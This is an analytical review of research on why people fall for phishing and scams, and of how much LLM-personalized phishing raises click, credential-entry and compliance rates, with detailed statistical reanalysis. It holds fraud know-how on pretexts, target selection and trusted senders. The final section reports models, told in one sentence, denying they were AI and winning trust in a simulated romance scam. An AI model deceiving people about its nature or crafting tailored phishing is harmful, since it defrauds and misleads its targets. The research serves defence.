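*Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model of Phishing Susceptibility* (Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng, 2016) presents the best-known account of why people fail to suspect phishing, and tests it in two experiments with simulated attacks. In the model, people are more likely to become suspicious of an email if they read it carefully, and less likely to if they judge it by rules of thumb, such as trusting a familiar logo. Their beliefs about how risky the internet is affect which way they read it. Email habits have a separate effect, because someone who checks messages all day may click before judging the email at all.

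An earlier study by Vishwanath suggests that email habits can outweigh careful reading. According to a summary by the security company CybSafe, careful reading slightly reduced the chance of falling for a simulated attack, but quick reading combined with strong email habits raised it enough to cancel the benefit.

The model does include a belief that email is generally safe, but the victim already holds it, so the attacker doesn't have to argue for it. *Gone Phish N'*, a University at Buffalo summary of the research, adds that even people who know about the threats can hold this belief and overlook warning signs. Someone could therefore give properly cautious answers in an attitude survey and still click.

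Vishwanath also objects to studying phishing in a laboratory. In the University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016), he points out that people who are asked whether an email is phishing look for signs of phishing, whereas most people pay little attention when reading their own email. Asking the question therefore makes participants suspicious, which a real attacker tries to avoid.

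### Premise alignment

The same people can ignore one phishing email and fall for the next. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, report on a unit of about 70 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government research agency. The unit's security officer sent them simulated phishing emails for four and a half years. Across the first 12 exercises, the click rate ranged from 1.6%, about one person, to 49.3%. Training doesn't explain the swings, since the rate drifted down on average but varied widely from one exercise to the next.

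For three further exercises in 2016, the researchers surveyed people who had clicked and people who hadn't. Both groups had noticed details of the email, but they interpreted them in light of their own work. Those who clicked worried about the consequences of not clicking, such as seeming unresponsive, while those who didn't click worried about the consequences of clicking, such as downloading malicious software. People gave these explanations afterwards, so they may be partly rationalizations, and they come from one small, security-conscious workplace. But fixed traits of the staff can't easily account for a thirtyfold difference within a single unit.

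NIST researchers turned this finding into a rating method called the Phish Scale. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains the method for people who run phishing tests. The rater counts cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or a disguised link, and rates premise alignment, which is how closely the email's story matches the recipient's work and circumstances. To rate alignment, the rater scores five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A total of 18 or more is strong alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak.

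As an illustration with invented scores, suppose a company's finance staff and its software developers both get the same email about an overdue invoice, near the end of the financial year:

| Element | Finance staff | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics a workplace process | 6 | 2 |
| Is relevant to the recipient's work | 8 | 0 |
| Fits current events | 4 | 4 |
| Raises concern about not clicking | 6 | 2 |
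| Resembles something covered in training (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| **Premise alignment** | **20 (strong)** | **4 (weak)** |

If the email contains few cues, the guide rates it "very difficult" to detect for the finance staff and "moderately difficult" for the developers. An email with many cues and strong alignment is also "moderately difficult", so a clumsy message that fits the recipient's job is about as hard to spot as a polished one that doesn't. Language models can remove mistakes and fit the story to the recipient, but only the second needs personal data.

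None of the five elements measures the quality of an argument. The scores depend on the judgement of a rater who knows the workplace, so two raters could disagree about the same email.

Distler observed fourteen employees of a European university at work, with their consent but without telling them that the study was about phishing. Each received a simulated spear-phishing email (one written for a particular recipient) that used a professor's name with the professor's permission. Unsafe responses were associated with requests that matched what the person was expecting and with a feeling of time pressure. Having colleagues around helped people detect the email, but those who fell for it told nobody. The sample is too small to estimate how much any of these factors matters, though the observations agree with the NIST surveys.

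### Authority, urgency and emotion

Advice about scams usually stresses authority and urgency, and fraudsters clearly use both. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) sets out seven principles drawn from hundreds of documented frauds. Frank Stajano is a computer scientist, and Paul Wilson presented *The Real Hustle*, a British television show that performed confidence tricks on hidden camera. Their first principle is distraction, which means that while something holds the victim's interest, the fraudster can do almost anything unnoticed. Another, social compliance, is that people are used to obeying authority and don't stop to question it. Others concern greed, following the crowd and time pressure.

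These principles describe what successful tricks have in common. They can't show how much each one contributes, because nobody ran those tricks with and without it. Experiments that do vary such features have given mixed results. Distler cites research that links authority and urgency to more clicking, and an experiment in which time pressure made people worse at recognizing phishing. But when Fischer and colleagues mailed imitation scam letters to the public, neither authority nor the size of the reward reliably affected how many people replied.

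The Phish Scale counts urgency and posing as an authority figure among the cues that may alert the recipient. CybSafe's *Why do people get phished?* summarizes a study of people targeted by a real phishing attempt, in which urgent wording drew readers' attention and may have distracted them from signs of fraud. Both effects could be real. Urgency may hurry a reader who already finds the story plausible, but give one who doesn't another reason to delete the message.

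There is less evidence on emotion. In *Consumers' response to mass market scam solicitations*, Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues sorted 215 real scam letters into four types, one of them highly emotional, and tested how willing people were to respond. In a later summary of this research, Wood (2024) attributes compliance to the benefits and risks that readers perceived. That explanation resembles ordinary decision-making more than panic, although a letter can't cause the same alarm as a phone call about an emptied bank account.

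### A prize letter that many people suspected

Prize scams fit the four steps less well, because the target often does become suspicious. Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Call to Claim your Prize*, modelled a letter on 25 successful scam letters from active investigations in Los Angeles. The letter told readers they had won money and should call a number to "activate" the prize.

In the first experiment, 211 American adults recruited online each read one of four versions of the letter. It claimed that the reader's details came either from well-known shops (Target, Costco and Walmart) or from an unnamed vendor, and it gave either a deadline or a vague request to hurry. Participants then rated how likely they were to call, from 1 to 7.

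The researchers had expected 5–10% to show interest, but 48.8% were at least somewhat likely to call. The four versions did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.22), though one comparison in a fuller analysis, among letters with a deadline, favoured the famous shops. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may have been too alike, and a deadline at the end of the month is not very urgent.

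Willingness to call was much more closely related to how large people thought the benefits were and how small the risks. Yet when asked about risks, 61% of participants mentioned that the letter might be a scam. Since 48.8% were willing to call, and the two figures add up to 109.8%, at least 9.8% of participants must have both mentioned a scam and been willing to call.

The second experiment added a fee. Each of 291 new participants read that activation was free, cost $5 or cost $100. Average willingness was 3.19 with no fee, 2.48 with the $5 fee and 2.39 with the $100 fee. Charging any fee reduced willingness, but raising it from $5 to $100 made almost no further difference. Overall, 25.7% were still at least somewhat likely to call, and to pay if the letter required it.

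No participant called a number or paid anything, and a letter shown in a university survey may seem safer than the same letter received by post. The order of the questions also weakens the evidence linking perceived risk to willingness to call. Participants rated the risks and benefits after saying how likely they were to call, so those who had just said they were likely to call had a reason to rate the risk as low.

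Even so, the result separates prize scams from most phishing. Wood and colleagues note that a phishing victim doesn't know they are a target, whereas someone who answers a prize letter knows they are contacting a sweepstakes company and weighs the possible prize against the risk. That decision is much more like evaluating a case, so better arguments could plausibly affect it.

### A call from an agency that didn't exist

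The best of these experiments for measuring behaviour rather than intentions simulated a government impersonation scam. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) posed as an invented "U.S. Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. All the participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but none knew about this experiment.

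In October and November 2021, participants received two letters about unusual activity on a file connected to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. Those with an email address on record also got emails. A live agent then tried to phone each person up to twice, supposedly to check whether the activity was authorized, and asked for personal information.

| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
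| Neither answered nor called | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| "Converted": engaged without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Most participants never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, just over half converted, a broad category that includes people who merely confirmed that they hadn't changed their account. About 12% of all participants, or nearly four in ten of those who spoke to the agent, gave some personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

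Yu and colleagues think that real fraud would succeed more often than their agent did, because criminals apply pressure and impersonate real agencies, and their agent did neither. But a criminal would need more than four digits to empty an account, and people may become warier as the requests grow. The experiment tested only one script, so it can't show which part of the approach worked.

People already wanted to protect their benefits, so the agent could present cooperation as the way to do that without changing anyone's views about pensions or government. The converts stood out most for their low awareness of scams. They scored no differently from the other groups on general trust or loneliness, and about 86% of them did not have dementia. Dementia was equally common among those who never answered. The sceptics had the highest financial literacy, which suggests that knowing what a real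 agency would ask for helps protect people.

### What personal data does in a fraud

In a debate, personal data helps a model choose among arguments, but the gain is small, perhaps because many arguments work about equally well on most people. A fraudster can use the same data in at least three other ways.

Personal data can make the pretext plausible. Someone who knows that a person works in finance, or has a parcel on the way, can choose a story with strong premise alignment. In the invented example above, sending the same invoice email to finance staff instead of developers raised its score from 4 to 20. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's consumer regulator, described a cruder version in a report on the psychology of scams, in which fraudsters personalize a mass mailing so that the offer seems unique to the reader.

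Personal data can also support an impersonation. A correct name or account detail makes a caller seem genuine because people assume that only the real organization would know it. Not having such details can expose the caller. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* (2026), an interview study from Hong Kong, one man was told on the phone that he had won a lucky draw and was asked for his name and identity card number. He replied that if he had entered, the caller would already have his name. Other interviewees described callers who said "guess who I am" and waited for the target to name a relative or friend. This trick lets a fraudster who has no data get a name to use from the victim.

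Finally, fraudsters can use data to choose whom to approach. Wood and colleagues describe how criminals buy and sell "suckers lists" of people who have responded to a scam. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 people would comply with a certain message, and that half of those 1,000 people are on a list of 10,000. A fraudster who writes only to the list gets a 5% success rate instead of 1% with the same message. An opinion experiment would miss this gain because researchers assign people to personalized and generic messages at random, so both groups contain the same mix of people.

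How well fraudsters can select victims probably depends on their data. Distler's review of earlier research found that age, gender and personality predict responses to phishing poorly. In Wood and colleagues' experiments, lower education predicted willingness to call, but loneliness and skill with numbers did not. So the demographic facts that opinion researchers usually give their models may be little better for selecting victims than for selecting arguments. A record of how someone responded before ought to be more informative, though this is uncertain. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had been defrauded before converted no more often than others, but there were only 56 of them, and many victims don't realize or admit what happened. A criminal's list may be better because it records actual responses.

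These uses don't guarantee a large gain. A generic message about a parcel or an expired password already fits many recipients' circumstances, so personal data has less to add. Click rates for AI-written phishing can directly test whether the gain is large, but the gain in opinion experiments is weak evidence either way.

### Long frauds do change beliefs

Deception is clearly different from persuasion in a fake parcel text, but much less so in a fraud that lasts for weeks. People don't send their savings to an unfamiliar trading platform out of habit, so the victim has to come to believe that the investment is sound. They usually raise doubts and may discuss them at length with the fraudster, which closely resembles the conversations in which models promoted conspiracy theories. A romance-baiting scam requires an even larger change, because the victim starts with no opinion about a stranger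 and ends up trusting them with money.

The OFT's account of drawn-out scams supports part of this comparison. Fraudsters get victims to comply in small steps, which makes them feel committed to continuing, and keep them focused on a huge reward that makes each payment look small. The commitment escalation strategy in the petition experiments worked in a similar way.

This is a good objection, and it means that no single answer about transfer can cover all fraud. But argument alone doesn't change an investment victim's beliefs. A fake account page showing rising profits feels like first-hand evidence, and a small successful withdrawal is more convincing than any explanation. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim accepts financial claims largely because they trust the person who seems to be making them. A nine-minute debate about housing policy can't measure that kind of trust, although one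 experiment has tracked it over seven days.

Disclosure also affects the romance and investment halves of such a scam differently. During the romance, victims usually don't know that anyone is selling anything. During the investment half, they may know that the other person wants them to invest, just as a study participant can know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind. But they don't know that the investment doesn't exist.

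### Which frauds are close to a debate?

The distance depends mainly on whether the target knows that someone is making a case and takes time to weigh it.

| Fraud | What the target has to believe | How far the target weighs a case | Distance from the opinion experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, password or invoice phishing | The sender is genuine | Hardly at all | Far |
| Message from a fake boss or relative | The sender is someone they know | Hardly at all, unless the request is unusual | Far |
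| Call from a fake bank or agency | The caller is official and something is at risk | A little, often under pressure | Fairly far |
| Prize letter | The prize may be real | Compares reward with risk, usually alone | Intermediate |
| Romance-baiting scam | The partner is real, and later the investment is too | Little at first, more once money comes up | Far at first, then fairly near |
| Investment pitch | The investment is sound | At length, with questions and answers | Near |

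The 5% gain from personal data in the British political experiments is a reasonable first guess at how much the data would improve a fraudster's arguments in an investment pitch. It leaves out any gain from choosing wealthy or trusting targets, or from inventing an offer to suit them. It isn't a reasonable first guess for parcel and password phishing, because there fraudsters use the data for something other than improving their arguments.

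A single fraud can also move along this range. Yu and colleagues' agent stopped after asking for information, but a criminal might go on to say that the victim's savings are in danger and must be moved today. Many people who gave four digits without thinking would then start asking questions, and the caller would need good answers.

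## Does personalization by a model raise phishing clicks?

Trials with harmless phishing emails most directly test whether personal data helps a fraudster more than it helps a model in a debate. In the largest trial, emails that language models had tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. But the two kinds of email went to rather different people, and among similar people the tailored emails got roughly one and a half to two times as many clicks. That is still a far larger gain than the 5% that personal data added to opinion change.

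### A message from a friend

Long before language models, a single personal fact could make phishing much more effective. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) sent Indiana University students a short message linking to a website that asked for their university username and password. The message appeared to come from a friend's address for some students and from an invented person at the university for others (Schneier on Security, *Phishing Studies*). Of the 94 students who heard from the stranger, 15 (16%) entered their login details, compared with 349 of the 487 (72%) who heard from an apparent friend, according to Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007).

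Both groups read the same words, so the gain came entirely from the sender's name. But the stranger's message was a weak comparison because it gave students almost no reason to click. A bank's or an employer's name can give people a reason to click without any personal data, so the 4.5-fold increase is probably close to the most that one personal fact can add.

In a later experiment, Hillman and colleagues (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. The employees engaged more with phrasing that people had personalized, but it was still unknown whether a model could personalize emails effectively for thousands of people at once.

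### Four kinds of email at one university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The trial was part of the university's mandatory phishing training, so the employees did not consent individually.

The researchers started with only email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address, and small language models condensed the results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a fixed list and wrote an email. This cost about three cents per person. The models were free and had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they could run on a single graphics card.

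The search found public information about 4,010 employees. Most of them got an email that the models had personalized, and 100 randomly chosen people got one that a phishing researcher had personalized by hand. The other 3,731 employees, about whom the search found nothing, got a generic email written by either GPT-4o or a person. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information.

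| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% (published as 10.0%) | All |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | All |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 15% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 15% |

The expert researcher got more than twice the models' click rate with the same kind of information. The researcher spent five minutes per target reading websites and two minutes writing, and chose from the same list of senders as the models. The sample is only 99 emails by one person, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' rate. The small models evidently could have made much better use of the information.

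Czybik and colleagues call the human result an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but a model could well write a better email than someone who has only two minutes. In a small side trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these, so the 10% probably understates what a criminal could now achieve.

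### Why "almost three times" is too high

Czybik and colleagues report that personalization by models "almost triples" the click rate, by a factor of 2.74. They seem to have divided the 10.8% click rate for all personalized emails, including the hand-written ones, by the 3.9% rate for all generic emails. For the emails that models personalized, the ratio is 2.6.

The published 10.0% click rate for personalized emails also has the wrong denominator. It is clicks divided by emails sent, while the generic rates are clicks divided by emails delivered. Correcting this raises the personalized rate to 10.4%.

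A more serious problem is that about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with no public information, while every personalized email went to someone with a public profile. These groups seem to behave differently, since 6.8% of the people with public information clicked on the model's generic email, compared with 3.2% of those without. Some people who don't appear on the web may rarely read their university email.

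The 600 people in the check allow a fairer comparison. The paper's appendix splits everyone with public information into thirds by the length of the profile the models wrote.

| Length of profile | Personalized by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
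| High | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All three | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |

(The paper prints 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic totals, again because it divides by emails sent.)

Among people with public information available, the personalized emails got 1.5 times as many clicks as the model's generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one. Pooling the two generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.5.

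The generic groups are small, and only 18 people with public information clicked on the model's generic email. The interval for that comparison runs from 0.96 to 2.4, and the kind of test the researchers used elsewhere gives a P value of about 0.06. None of the thirds shows a clear difference on its own. If the researchers had sent the model's generic email to about 1,000 people with public information instead of 300, they would have had a good chance of finding out whether personalization raised clicks.

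If personal data helped with phishing only as much as it helped in the British political experiments, the click rate for the model's generic messages would have risen from 6.8% to about 7.2%. The observed rate with personalization was 10.4%, a proportional gain of roughly 50%, which is ten times as large. So the opinion results probably understate the gain in clicks by a lot, even after these corrections.

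Later descriptions of the trial give different figures for its main result. The abstract for the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 still has "almost triples". *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4 times in its text and three times in its subtitle. BIFOLD doesn't explain the lower figure, which could be the published 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the rate for the human-written generic email. That calculation would still compare people with profiles to a group in which most people had none.

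### Did the personal details matter, or the topic?

The emails also differed in topic. The model's generic email invited people to take a survey about communication at the university. The human-written one copied the style of a password scam the university had used in earlier training. The personalized emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, and each came from a sender chosen to suit the recipient.

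A conference invitation sent to every academic in the same field might have done almost as well. To find out, Czybik and colleagues would have needed another group that got messages on the same topics from the same senders, but without the individual details.

For a fraudster, choosing the topic is part of personalization. But the difference between a well-chosen topic and individual details still matters for judging the danger of personal data, because a criminal can guess that university staff attend conferences without looking anyone up. If the topic caused most of the increase in clicks, keeping individual details off the web would offer little protection.

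In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) showed how much the sender and topic can matter. They sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university in Texas. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then edited the human versions slightly so that each pair matched in sender, subject and urgency.

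The click rate was 21.5% for a request that appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor, 8.4% for an email about a campus event and 4.7% for a job offer from an unknown colleague. The writer made much less difference, with overall click rates of 12.2% for GPT-4's emails and 10.9% for the professional's. GPT-4 had a clear advantage only on the event email (10.3% vs. 6.7%).

The supervisor email contained very little personal data. Its writers produced one template, and software filled in names that the university publishes in its staff directory. As in Jagatic and colleagues' experiment, knowing whom the recipient trusts may have been more useful than a long profile. But the supervisor email also had a different topic from the other two, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra clicks came from the supervisor's name.

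### More data, fewer clicks

In the Braunschweig trial, people with the longest profiles clicked half as often as the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If personal details made phishing more effective, these people should have clicked most.

The personalized emails seem to have lost much of their advantage among people with long profiles. These people may just be warier of phishing, but they clicked on the generic emails about as often as the others did. For the two generic emails together, the click rates were 5.5% for short profiles, 6.6% for medium ones and 5.5% for long ones. With 10 to 12 clicks in each group, though, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

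Czybik and colleagues think the models used the extra material badly. They compared the words in each profile with those in the web pages it was based on, using a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. At the 60th percentile, similarity was 0.40 for short profiles and 0.20 for long ones. Emails written from long profiles also reused slightly fewer of the profile's words and had less to do with its main subjects. A model tended to stick to the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased and wrote vaguer emails when it had many.

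The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, a difference probably too small to have halved the click rate by itself. The difference between the profiles and their sources is larger and allows another explanation. The researchers sorted people by how much the model had written about them, which isn't quite the same as how much the web contains about them. Some profiles may have been long because the model padded them, or because it mixed in facts about someone with a similar name, as it occasionally did. An email that mentions the wrong research project is easy to recognize as a fake.

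The drop may also be due to who the recipients were. Established academics probably tended to have longer profiles, and they get so many conference invitations that another one may not interest them. This would reduce clicks on the personalized emails without making them more careful about a password reset.

Czybik and colleagues can't rule out any of these explanations because they didn't randomly vary how much the models knew about a given person. Francia and colleagues came closer in their survey of 180 American workers, since every participant judged emails from all four levels of workplace detail. Each added level raised the average rating of how convincing an email was by 2.4 points out of 100, and raised the odds that participants said they would open the link by 28%. Over the three steps from the employer's name alone to a shared project with a coworker, the odds roughly doubled (1.28³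 ≈ 2.1). If 10% of people said they would open the link in the least personalized email, about 19% would say so for the most personalized one.

These participants had typed in the facts themselves, so the model started from accurate information. Even then, some added details made them suspicious, as when an email got something wrong, was vague about a project, or used a channel that their workplace wouldn't use for such a request. Francia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who received more information about a target wrote messages that deceived more recipients.

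So more data probably helps a phisher who has the facts right and uses them well. The survey measured only stated intentions, but the Braunschweig researcher's 24.2% result suggests the same thing. The small models' poor results with long profiles may therefore be temporary.

### From 12% to 54%

The most quoted figures on AI phishing come from a much smaller experiment. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities, and randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

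| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| By human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| By a model | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| By a model, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

For the last two groups, a tool built mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for each person and wrote an email about their interests. The tool found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases.

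Personalization probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 12% to 54%, because the control email was poor. Heiding and colleagues made it by rewriting real spam until email providers stopped blocking it. The other emails used established persuasion techniques and offered something a student or researcher might want, so they would probably have drawn more clicks than the spam even without personal details.

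The experts' email was a broad invitation to join a research project, designed to suit people from many fields, and it did as well as emails that a model had tailored to each recipient's work. Either the individual details added little to a well-chosen offer, or the experts' better writing made up for not having them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group got a generic email from the model.

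The experts' result is also less reliable than it looks. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 8 people (72%) clicked in that group. Only 5 people (38%) clicked in the 13 emails without the error. With groups this small, the true rate for the model's emails could be anywhere from 36% to 71%, so the experiment doesn't show that models and experts are equally good.

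The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" for a $5 gift card or donation, and had told the researchers their field and university. They expected emails from strangers about their interests, while the Braunschweig staff had been warned about phishing. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 10%, although the better models may also have contributed.

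*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing with language models, cites industry reports that AI phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found the same figures in a study of 101 volunteers, but the review's wording suggests that they come from real criminal campaigns.

### Older people and trained staff

People who fall for fraud are often neither students nor university employees. Carrier Management (2025) describes a test that Heiding ran with the news agency Reuters, in which 108 older Americans, all unpaid volunteers, received phishing emails written by five chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude.

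That figure is the share of people who clicked, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per email. The test also had no human-written or generic emails for comparison. It shows that commercial chatbots would write phishing emails that some older people click on, but not whether personal data would have made those emails more effective.

Training complicates the comparison between generic and personalized emails. A week before the first phishing emails, the Braunschweig staff got a briefing that included learning materials and advised them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more without a warning. They and BIFOLD conclude that personalization would have an even larger effect elsewhere.

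People without training or a warning would probably click more often, but the ratio of personalized to generic click rates could well be lower among them. Training often uses generic templates, and the human-written generic email closely resembled one that staff had already seen. If staff had learned to recognize that template, training lowered the generic click rate more than the personalized one, making personalization look more effective than it would among people who had never seen such a template.

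Earlier campaigns at the same university fit this explanation. In 2024, similar password emails got clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff, compared with 4.1% in the new trial. Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

Elsewhere, trained people still clicked fairly often. The university in Bethany and colleagues' study required annual security training, sent weekly scam warnings and ran monthly phishing tests, but more than a fifth of recipients clicked on the supervisor email. Employees in IT and information security clicked in 13.4% of cases, slightly more than the 11.5% average, though there were only 201 of them. At the Israeli financial institution, the timing of training before a simulated email made no significant difference to clicks.

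Hydari and colleagues tracked the same university staff across 17 campaigns. Employees who clicked on an email immediately saw a page explaining their mistake. In the next campaign, 20.0% of them clicked again, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked. The page may still have reduced clicking, because people who click once probably differ from people who don't.

A fraudster who emailed only people who had clicked before would have roughly doubled the click rate, about the same gain as the models got by tailoring emails in Braunschweig.

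### Before and after the click

These trials mostly didn't test whether the emails would reach the inbox. Bethany and colleagues let their emails bypass the university's filters, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over an employee's account. Czybik and colleagues put their server on a list of approved senders. When they tested the university's spam filter separately, it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. By contrast, about 5% of ordinary phishing attempts got past the filters at the Texas university. Well-written emails from a clean address may therefore gain more from getting past the filter than from persuading the reader, and generic emails written by a model could have the same advantage.

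A phisher usually still needs a password after the click. Bethany and colleagues recorded who entered data on the page behind the link, but neither Czybik and colleagues nor Heiding and colleagues measured this step.

| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, about work | 21.5% | 10.9% | 50% |
| University office, about an event | 8.4% | 3.3% | 39% |
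| Unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% | 23% |

The emails that got more clicks also got a larger share of clickers to enter data. The supervisor email drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer but ten times as many data entries, so comparing clicks alone would understate the difference. People who click out of curiosity may stop at a login page, while people who believe they are answering their boss have a reason to log in. If personalization works by making the sender more credible, it could increase password entry more than it increases clicks.

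The 34 people who entered data and answered a questionnaire gave similar reasons. They agreed most strongly that the internal email address had made them trust the message (4.8 out of 5), and less strongly that urgency had influenced them (3.4). Respondents mentioned checking the sender's address and looking for spelling mistakes, but neither check helps when the address is real and the text has no errors.

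Across all three emails, 44% of those who clicked entered data. Other estimates are much lower. In Hydari and colleagues' campaigns, credential submissions were about a quarter as common as clicks. Jagatic and colleagues cite an old Gartner survey in which 19% of people said they had clicked on a phishing link and 3%, about one-sixth as many, said they had given up financial or personal information. Bethany and colleagues cite research on real phishing websites, where at least 7.4% of visitors gave up their credentials and later had fraudulent transactions.

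That last figure is the closest to actual fraud, and it suggests that most clicks earn a criminal nothing. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which have a median of 2.35%. Nobody knows whether phishing converts at a similar rate.

The most relevant evidence comes from a master's thesis. Brachten (2025) sent staff at a professional services company simulated phishing emails, some generic and some personalized by GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Emails personalized by either model got significantly more clicks and more completed actions than generic ones, and the smaller model did about as well as the larger one.

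But the generic emails came from the company's earlier campaigns, so differences in season, topic or staff could explain part of that gain. A randomly assigned control group, like the one planned in Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, would have avoided this problem.

Brachten also compared emails tailored to the organization with emails tailored to the individual, and the organizational version got more people to complete the action. Brachten suspects that too much individual detail sometimes made people wary. The result fits the success of the broad invitation in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, and it suggests that knowing where someone works may give a phisher much of the benefit of personalization. The right individual fact can still add a lot, as the friend's name did at Indiana University, but a criminal may get more passwords by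 using one trusted name than by including many personal details.

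## Can a conversation with a model obtain trust, data or money?

The phishing trials mostly measured responses to a single email, but many frauds depend on conversations, some lasting weeks. Researchers have had models befriend people over seven days, phone them, ask about their private lives, and advise them on investments and purchases. Participants often did what the model suggested when little was at stake, such as installing a free app or picking a different book. There is less evidence that models can persuade people to hand over money, and none of these experiments compared a model that had personal data with one that didn't.

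### Seven days on WhatsApp

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing so far to a controlled test of a romance-baiting scam. Twenty-two volunteers recruited through a university chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and didn't mention that one partner was a trained person and the other a model.

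Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. The model's persona began with small talk and personal stories, fell ill on day four to win sympathy, and on day five mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On day seven it asked the participant to download and review the app, which was real and harmless.

Passing for a human required additional software as well as a good prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and the other software split them into short bursts, added typos and delays, restarted the chat after long silences, and supplied summaries of the previous days. Getting the model to deny that it was an AI took only one sentence of instructions. In separate tests, Gressel and colleagues put five versions of the question to models from three companies, 20 times each, and no model admitted to being an AI.

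At the end of the week, participants rated the model as more trustworthy overall than the human partner (P = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, which included being able to talk freely to the partner (P = 0.004), and less certain for reliability, such as keeping promises (P = 0.076). When the partners made their requests, 46% of participants installed the model's app and 18% installed the human partner's.

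### Ten installs against four

With 22 participants, those percentages mean about 10 and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test for it.

Every participant had both partners, so the right test is a paired one, such as McNemar's. It ignores people who did the same thing for both partners and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If *k* people installed both apps, then 10 − *k* installed only the model's and 4 − *k* only the person's, which leaves *n* = 14 − 2*k* people who treated the partners differently. The exact two-sided P value is

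*P* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, 4 − *k*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. If nobody installed both apps, this gives 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 16,384 = 0.18. The paper doesn't report the overlap, so any of these rows could be the true one:

| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the person's | Neither | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
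| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |

The result is significant only if all four people who installed the person's app also installed the model's. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would be expected to install both (10 × 4 / 22 ≈ 1.8), which gives a P value around 0.11. Some people probably install apps for anyone who asks, which would make a larger overlap more likely. So the model may well have been better at getting people to comply, but this is much less certain than its lead in trust.

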